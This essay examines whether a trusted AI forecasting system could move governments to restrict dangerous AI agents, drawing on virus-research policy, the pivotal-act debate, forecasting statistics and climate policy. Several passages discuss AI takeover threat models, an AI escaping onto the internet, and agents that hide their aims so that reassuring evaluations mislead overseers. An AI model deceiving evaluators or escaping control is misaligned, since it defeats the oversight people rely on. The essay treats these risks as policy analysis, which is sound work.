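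Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long campaigned against gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report their own projects. NIH said it strongly supported the order. If Ebright is right, the staff relied on to carry out the policy did not share top officials' belief in the warning. A forecast addressed only to ministers would do little to persuade such staff.

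The earlier review system could be too strict as well as too lax. One team told Undark that it applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened Covid-19 virus. It spent hundreds of hours on the paperwork and learned in July 2024 that the reviewers had rejected the proposal, partly because the results might no longer be useful after such a long delay. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, as saying that the 2026 policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

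The most dangerous mistake a government could make with AI would be to speed up its development. Generals who read a forecast that agents could overpower their state would also learn that agents are powerful. The MIRI staff member quoted earlier worries about this, and argues that officials who hear mainly about bad people using superintelligent AI will conclude that their own side should build it first.

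Officials could ask a predictor to estimate the risk if their own government races to build the most powerful agent, as well as the risk if agents stay legal and the risk if states restrict them. They could also ask about restrictions as civil servants would really enforce them, with the usual delays and evasions. These forecasts could help, but only if a government wants to ask for them.

### Persuasion or force

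In a second essay from 2022, Critch argues that even if governments are this clumsy, a developer with a powerful and obedient AI need not use it to stop its rivals directly. Well before the AI is powerful enough to do that, it will probably have surprising capabilities that the developer can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. A proven forecasting record would be one such demonstration.

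Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm, because the company has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and because the plan frightens other laboratories into moving faster. He does think humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones preparing to use them.

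Yudkowsky replied that this was impossible in practice and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be "vastly simpler". Another reader pointed out that the world already had ideas for regulating the research and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. About a year later, that reader conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than the reader had expected from the comparison. The US funding ban of 2026 also meets part of Yudkowsky's challenge.

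Critch's opponents object that he lists the downsides of a pivotal act without comparing its chance of success with that of regulation. The objection is fair, but force may not have the better chance. As another reader pointed out, governments would treat a company that destroyed the world's AI chips as an enemy and then rebuild the factories. To make its act last, the company would need to defeat or control every major state, using an AI that nobody fully trusts.

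Yudkowsky is pessimistic about governments for a separate reason. He grants that they might control AI chips if few companies can make them, as they have partly controlled uranium and centrifuges. But he thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because more powerful AI brings more wealth until it passes an unpredictable point and destroys the world. He also worries that better software can keep reducing the hardware AI needs.

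An accurate predictor could supply the label, but it would do nothing about the gold or the software. A state that knew exactly where the danger began would still have a strong incentive to go right up to that point.

### The argument from lateness

Even a government that makes the right choice may act too late. The 2025 executive order gave officials 120 days to write the permanent policy on virus research, and they took 441. The policy then gave research institutions 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their review bodies. The president and his senior health officials publicly supported the restriction, yet that deadline falls about 20 months after he signed the order and seven years after Covid-19 emerged.

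This is not unusually slow. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant with experience of such work said campaigners usually allow six to ten years for major legislation. If a predictor needed two years to establish its record, and a government then moved at the pace of the virus policy, restrictions would be in place about three years and eight months after the predictor's release. People who expect dangerous agents before then have reason not to rely on the predictor to bring about restrictions in time.

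Governments can act faster when they fund the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research within two days of the executive order. It could do this because it was paying for the research. Most frontier AI companies rely on private money, so a government would need other powers to freeze their work, and those powers would have to be in place beforehand.

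The predictor may also arrive late. Companies building agents have more money and computing power than LawZero, and they can earn more by selling agents than LawZero can by selling probabilities. If the predictor lags behind their agents, it has to forecast the behavior of systems more capable than itself. If it catches up, anyone who obtains it can turn it into a powerful agent, so it could add to the danger unless its owners guard it well.

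In Yudkowsky's view, AI could astonish experts in fields such as mathematics for years without giving anyone the means to stop other builders. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he said he could easily imagine an AI proving a famous mathematical conjecture before the world ends. But he thought theorem-proving had no path to pivotal impact, while designing molecular machinery did.

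But a forecaster can give a useful warning without being more capable than the system it forecasts. A seismologist can't predict the day of an earthquake but can say that a city lies on a dangerous fault, which is enough to justify a building code. Christiano, who rejects pivotal acts, also expects people to learn a good deal from weaker AI systems and their failures before anyone builds one capable of taking over. If he is right, a predictor could begin warning early and become more convincing as those failures accumulate. If capabilities jump suddenly, the early forecast may be the only one, and it will rest on less evidence than later forecasts would have.

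### Why MIRI now asks governments for a halt

MIRI popularized the idea that someone would have to carry out a pivotal act, and its leaders now ask governments for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. This looks like a concession to the forecasting reply. Soares, who thought in 2022 that a pandemic had taught governments almost nothing, now spends much of his time trying to persuade them.

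The MIRI staff member who discussed what officials can judge also gave a less flattering reason for the change. If AI were easy to direct toward concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the staff member wrote, the priority would be to use it to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. MIRI would therefore still prefer a pivotal act if it thought that anyone could safely build the AI to perform one. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who does not speak for MIRI, reads its strategy the same way in *Seth Herd's Shortform*. He thinks its leaders expect the campaign for a halt to fail and have chosen it as the "least-doomed strategy" available.

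So the change amounts to accepting that governments are the right ones to stop builders and that persuading them is worth a serious attempt, but not that the attempt will probably work. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about understanding in the book's supplement is also narrower than it may seem. They call poor understanding the main obstacle to recognizing the threat, but they don't say it is the main obstacle to acting on it.

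MIRI's campaign uses books, briefings and ordinary argument, which anyone can begin today without first building a trusted AI predictor. A strict halt might even prevent anyone from training a predictor as capable as the forecasting reply needs, unless the agreement made an exception for systems without goals. Officials would then have to decide whether a given system really had no goals.

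## The case that forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot earn such authority

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has good enough grounds for the kind of probability estimate the forecasting reply depends on. Because their objection is about evidence, it applies even to a forecaster with no stake in the answer. They were writing about human forecasters, but an AI forecaster would face most of the same problems.

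Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts an industry because of a probability must justify that probability to the people who lose money or freedom as a result. A bookmaker doesn't have to explain the odds on a horse race, because nobody has to take the bet. The government can only pass on the justification the forecaster supplies. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify such a probability, and they think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

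One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

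A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

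Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment and point to their past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this approach for geopolitics. But if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the prediction, because elections and alien landings have too little in common. They think such a record is no reason to believe a forecast of AI extinction either.

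Scientist AI would at least show its reasoning, as in the earlier example where 27.5 of the forecast's 30 percentage points came from the theory that capable agents seek power. A critic could then ask why that theory deserved a weight of 50%. The weight depends on how well the theory fits the data and how simple it is. If all the theories fit the data about equally well, simplicity determines the weight, and a minister would have to defend shutting down an industry on the grounds that one theory takes fewer bits to write down.

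A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI also lacks a natural baseline. A forecaster can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI would not exist without human action. It is also unrealistic to assume that developers would improve their systems' abilities but not their reliability, because customers want products that follow instructions. A pair of conditional forecasts avoids part of this problem by comparing two specific policies, although nobody can check the forecast for the policy that governments reject.

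### What Narayanan and Kapoor think now

Both think AI is important. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is something like a separate species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while announcing a new research organization in November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

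Kapoor and colleagues now want to get early warnings through measurement. Most tests of whether AI can automate research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and the team sees a widening gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They therefore give agents long, messy projects, including original AI research, and ask experts to review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected the papers in the first round. The team will need to repeat the test regularly, as it plans to, because such results go out of date within months.

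This is closer to the forecasting reply than the 2024 essay was, because it treats the danger as something evidence could reveal. The disagreement is now more about how to respond. Kapoor and colleagues criticize opponents of the AI industry who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want much more effort put into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. If they trusted an alarming forecast, they might therefore recommend stronger defenses rather than a ban on agents.

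### How forecasters earn trust

The usual grade for a forecaster is the Brier score, which averages the squared-error penalty described earlier over many questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance gets 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Calibration alone is a low standard. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest can also be perfectly calibrated, and is far more useful. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

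Checking calibration takes a surprising number of questions. Suppose a predictor gives a 10% chance to each of n events, when the true rate is 5%. Even if 10% were right, luck would make the observed rate stray from it, typically by one standard error, or √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). Statisticians usually start to doubt a forecast when the gap reaches about two standard errors. Evaluators therefore need

2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n) = 0.05,

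which gives n = 144. If the forecasts were right, about 14 of the 144 events would happen, and at the true rate about 7 would. Even then, the count would be low enough to expose the error only about half the time.

Testing a predictor takes more questions when the events are rarer. Detecting the error takes 784 questions if the predictor assigns 2% to events whose true probability is 1%, and about 16,000 if it assigns 0.1% when the true probability is 0.05%. The events also have to be independent, because a thousand forecasts that all depend on whether one company releases one model contain little more information than a single forecast.

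Forecasters cannot build a useful track record by predicting human extinction. Nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true, and each year of survival is almost equally likely whether the risk over the century is 0.1% or 10%, so surviving another year barely helps show which estimate is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the more accurate forecaster to reliably get the better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

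These totals are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, luck affects both scores equally on the 99% of questions where they agree. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%.

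Unlike a person, an AI predictor could answer 100,000 questions, so evaluators could check whether it exaggerates rare risks in general. This part of the critique is therefore weaker against machines than against people. Evaluators would still have to assume that the predictor judges human extinction as well as it judges other rare events, such as rare movements in share prices.

### The record of AI forecasters

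AI has quickly caught up with people at forecasting ordinary questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, still did modestly better than the best language models. The comparison used ForecastBench, a continuing test that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, the score someone would get by missing by 32 percentage points on every question. In July 2026 the institute judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the gap had probably closed.

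Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares machines that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment between the two becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

Live contests avoid the problem. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the forecasting website Metaculus's seasonal cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time. According to an AFP report from October, AI systems took the top two places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville says he thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they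 could not compete. He also works with an AI forecasting company.

Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question for each season. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
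| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But the bots differ greatly in quality, so it matters which ones are used. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals did better than every bot. A government would need records like these to choose well among them.

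Some people point to profits instead of scores. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it, so one success is weak evidence that AIs forecast well.

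### Why this skill may not carry over

ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster can do well on many of these questions by starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little for the news. This works because next month usually resembles last month, and forecasters soon learn from the results when they have adjusted too much. Forecasters asked about extinction by 2100 have no past rate to start from and no results to learn from. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

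Questions about policy are harder for AI models too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers told him that they expect gradual improvement, but that the models are probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The impressive results therefore come mostly from ordinary questions, while a government would ask conditional ones.

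The institute has found a clever way to test forecasts of cause and effect using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to compare what happens under each choice, which nobody can do with a real country. The results may show whether machines are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones. But a game has fixed rules, and much of the disagreement about AI is over what rules govern its effects.

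### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have done particularly badly on AI itself. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

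AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, by the end of the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of prize problems in mathematics. He counts this among the forecasts that proved too low. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since one in every 20 events with a 5% chance should happen, but a long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence.

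Narayanan and Kapoor expected forecasters to make the opposite error and overestimate the risk, at least for extinction. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that worry about AI draws people into forecasting, and that a high estimate can signal loyalty to the cause. The logarithmic score may also push unsure forecasters to lean high, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a 0% chance to something that then happens.

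They may be right even if forecasters also underestimate AI. A forecaster might underestimate how quickly agents will improve and still exaggerate the chance that very capable agents would kill everyone. An official could correct for the first mistake by assuming that AI will arrive sooner than forecasters expect. But there are no results from which to estimate a correction for extinction forecasts, and a number that officials have adjusted by hand no longer has the neutrality that made it attractive.

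### Experts who argued and still disagreed

If the evidence settled the matter, well-informed people would presumably converge on an answer after discussing it at length. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, forecast the dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored yet, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's long-term forecasts, on the theory that careful thinkers would expect other careful thinkers to end up near the truth.

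Narayanan and Kapoor give these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. Their written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the participants were speculating much as anyone else would.

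They also advised readers who wanted to trust one of the groups to choose the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. These results give an official no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

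The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. After long discussion, the worried group's median estimate was 20%, more than 160 times the skeptics' median of 0.12%.

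Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. The answer to one of the best they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the skeptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Part of their disagreement was therefore about timing, but knowing this does little to help a government that has to decide now whether to restrict agents.

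According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the organizers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. An AI predictor would have no pride to defend, but it would still need some view of how the world works. People with a different view could reject its forecast for the same reasons they rejected one another's.

### Testing a predictor on smaller events

Supporters of the forecasting reply can answer that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to test a predictor. It could forecast how often agents will break their instructions in next month's evaluations, how many serious incidents companies will report, or whether a new safeguard will still work after six months. Each year, such questions could easily supply the 144 answers needed in the earlier example. A machine that did well on them would also stand out, because forecasters have done so badly on AI, and its record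 would be on the relevant subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on future milestones, but they warn that the milestones have to be meaningful. When they wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The Metaculus question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it hardly mattered for policy.

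Even a perfect record on incidents and evaluations would cover only part of the path to catastrophe. Suppose a well-tested predictor gives an 80% chance that developers build agents able to overpower people, a 50% chance that one of them then tries, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it at first. If x is the chance that people never regain control after that, the overall risk is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × x = 0.2x.

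Someone who thinks x is 2% gets an overall risk of 0.4%, and someone who thinks it is 60% gets 12%. The numbers are invented, but these two risks roughly match the superforecasters' median in the tournament and the AI experts' upper quartile. Testing would have settled the other three figures but left the disagreement almost as wide as before.

Small disasters are a useful guide to large ones only if something reliable connects them, as physics does for asteroids. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers extrapolating in the same way from deaths caused by AI. There are too few such deaths for a good trend line, titotal argues, and a line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction while describing only today's technology.

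Agents could also make the evidence misleading. If weaker agents hide their aims, as Bengio and colleagues fear, a long run of reassuring evaluations could precede a disaster. A predictor that forecast all of those results correctly would have an excellent record until the disaster happened. Scientist AI is supposed to consider hidden aims as one explanation for good behavior, but it could not use a test to distinguish harmless agents from deceptive ones if both would behave identically in it.

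Experiments that do separate the two could still change minds if enough of them supported the same conclusion. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12%, a finding that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise would raise that estimate to about 1.2%. A second independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 11%, and a third to 55%. This may be the best answer to the disappointing result from Rosenberg and colleagues, whose participants judged the effect of single questions. But the findings would have to be strong, independent and early enough to be useful.

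### Acting without an agreed probability

Bengio also gives governments a reason to act that does not require agreement on the probability of catastrophe. He and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the principle that people should take precautions against possible severe and irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. He has said that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

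Simple arithmetic supports him. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying means 80 million expected deaths, and the 0.12% chance that the skeptics gave means nearly 10 million. Two officials could therefore disagree as widely as the groups in that study and both conclude that a moderately expensive restriction was worthwhile, if they expected it to remove much of the risk.

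Narayanan and Kapoor compare this arithmetic to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. If the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning can justify almost any policy against almost any danger. The comparison works well against people who include every future generation that might live in the loss. It is weaker against Bengio, because a 1% chance is not tiny and the loss of 8 billion lives is finite. His critics can still ask how anyone knows that the chance is 1% and not one in a million.

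A government that wants to be cautious also has to know which policy is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If so, a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against restrictions. A commenter replied that people who find forecasts of extinction baseless cannot be confident about which policies make it more likely. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a sensible rule for most laws, but they concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential danger, it may be too late.

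They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report incidents would probably qualify, but a ban on capable agents would not, because it would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly tells policymakers that they need not ask experts for a probability, because experts can express uncertainty in other ways when evidence is scarce.

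The precautionary argument supports restricting agents more than it supports building a predictor. Officials who accept it already have enough reason to act, even on the skeptics' estimate. Those who reject it because they distrust the numbers will ask why a machine's number is any better. A trusted forecast matters most to people in between, who would act at 5% but not at 0.1%, and people differ widely on how high the probability must be to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

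Officials who are already convinced would still have to decide what to restrict and how. They would need to know how many developers would evade a given rule, how much work would move abroad and what the rule would cost. Earlier regulations offer some precedent for these questions, and the outcomes are known within a few years, so a predictor could build a track record by having its forecasts checked against them.

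## What happened when governments were warned about climate change

Climate scientists have a physical theory, decades of measurements to check it against, and an advisory body in which governments take part. That is most of what Narayanan and Kapoor find missing from forecasts of AI catastrophe. If good forecasts were enough to make states restrict something profitable and dangerous, states should have restricted greenhouse gas emissions by now.

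### What scientists forecast

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that waiting to see might mean waiting until it was too late. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

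The public took little notice until June 23, 1988, when James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was warming. An essay in the magazine Asterisk dates the start of modern climate science to that testimony. Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the same year. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing as usual. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade.

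The 1990 figure was too high, but it was a conditional forecast, and the condition was not met. A climate model estimates how much warming will follow if people emit a given amount, and it cannot know how much they will emit. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored 17 old projections in two ways. When they simply compared projected with measured temperatures, 10 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. They then compared the ratio

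response = warming ÷ change in forcing,

where forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. By this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent. To see the difference, imagine a model that projected 0.9°C of warming from 3 units of forcing. If the world then received only 2 units and warmed by 0.6°C, the forecast was 50% too high although the model's physics was exactly right.

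Hansen's middle projection overestimated warming because it assumed that the world would emit more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than it did. Governments restricted CFCs in the meantime to protect the ozone layer.

A government deciding whether to restrict AI agents would want two forecasts, one for each policy, but nobody can check the forecast for the policy that states reject. Hausfather's method partly solves this problem for climate forecasts. Scientists can learn something about the emissions path the world did not take, because the same physics governs both paths. Nobody has yet found a quantity that connects ordinary AI incidents to a catastrophe the way forcing connects emissions to warming.

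### What governments did

Governments signed a convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but the convention didn't specify the level. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 a few months earlier against any treaty that spared developing countries similar commitments, and the US never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, but let each country choose its own pledge.

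Global emissions kept rising, but more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the latest Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual comparison of emissions with the agreed goals. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, so annual emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024.

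UNEP also projects how much the world will warm by 2100. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, and those for 2026 come from *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* in Hürriyet Daily News.

| Year of report | Under current policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

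A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. Projected warming under governments' pledges then rose in 2026. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) links this rise to the US decision to abandon its pledge.

UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. The most ambitious path still possible would require countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but keeping all their pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15%.

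The US is also leaving the institutions through which governments receive and discuss the warnings. On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced its withdrawal from 66 international organizations. Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the 1992 convention and the IPCC among them. The White House said many of the 66 promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect later that month, and its exit from the convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

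The other governments still meet but are struggling to agree. At the annual UN summit in November 2026, the European Union and Panama rejected a draft agreement that did not mention fossil fuels, and the talks ran past their deadline (International Business Times, *COP31 Climate Talks Are Collapsing Because Of Divisions Over Fossil Fuels*, 2026).

### Why governments did not do more

Much of the reluctance to cut emissions comes from the cost and timing of the cuts rather than from doubt about the forecasts. People pay for the cuts now, while most of the benefit comes decades later. An official who discounts the future by 4% a year values $100 of damage in 50 years at $14 today. According to the Asterisk essay, most people in surveys accept mainstream climate science and favor action in general terms, but aren't willing to pay much for it.

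The benefits of cutting emissions are also spread over the whole world. Suppose a country that would suffer 3% of global climate damage can spend $1 billion on cuts that prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide. The world gains $4 billion overall, but the country itself avoids only $150 million of damage. A better forecast might correct the $5 billion estimate, but the country's share would still be 3%, so it would have the same reason to let others pay.

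Doubt about climate science did matter in some places, and companies helped to spread it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that between 63% and 83% of the internal projections that the oil company Exxon's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. On average the scientists expected 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened, yet for years the company publicly emphasized how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

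Oreskes and Erik Conway had argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that such campaigns were the main obstacle to climate policy. The Asterisk essay rejects this and blames the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the difficulty of getting countries to act together. The international record supports the essay. According to UNEP's summary, excerpted on a climate blog as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions rose in 124 countries over the past decade and fell in 63. American oil companies' publicity can hardly explain most of those increases. It probably had more effect in the US, where it gave politicians who disliked the cost of action a respectable reason to wait.

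A trusted AI predictor would make that kind of campaign harder. But Exxon's managers went on selling oil even though their own scientists had given them a trustworthy forecast.

Party loyalty has also limited the effect of the evidence in the US. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the 1992 convention, and President Trump, also a Republican, is now withdrawing the country from it. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that Trump calls global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. The Democratic figure had risen by about 20 percentage points over the previous decade, while the Republican figure had hardly changed.

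This is evidence against the idea that a forecaster can earn authority through a long record of accuracy alone. Climate forecasters had a better record in 2022 than in 2012, but this made almost no difference to one of the two parties. An AI predictor might avoid this problem if both parties began to rely on it for ordinary matters before it made any forecasts about banning agents.

The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who argues that scientists put climate change on the agenda largely by presenting it as a security threat with uncertain and possibly catastrophic consequences, without first having to turn the uncertainty into a calculable risk. If Allan is right, a government might consider the danger from AI agents before there is an agreed estimate of its probability. A better estimate would then be more useful for deciding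 how much to restrict the agents than for getting the government's attention.

### The IPCC as a model for an AI adviser

The IPCC is the best-known attempt to give all governments the same trusted advice. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work this takes. For its sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, the IPCC selected more than 700 authors, and thousands of experts reviewed their drafts. Government delegates then went through the summaries for policymakers with the authors and approved them line by line.

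Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, so any of them can try to weaken an inconvenient sentence, although the authors can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report. But because governments have already agreed to every line, they rarely dispute the summaries afterward in UN climate talks. Buck and colleagues argue that producing this shared official account is a core function of the IPCC, and that AI might be excellent at summarizing the science but undermine the agreement.

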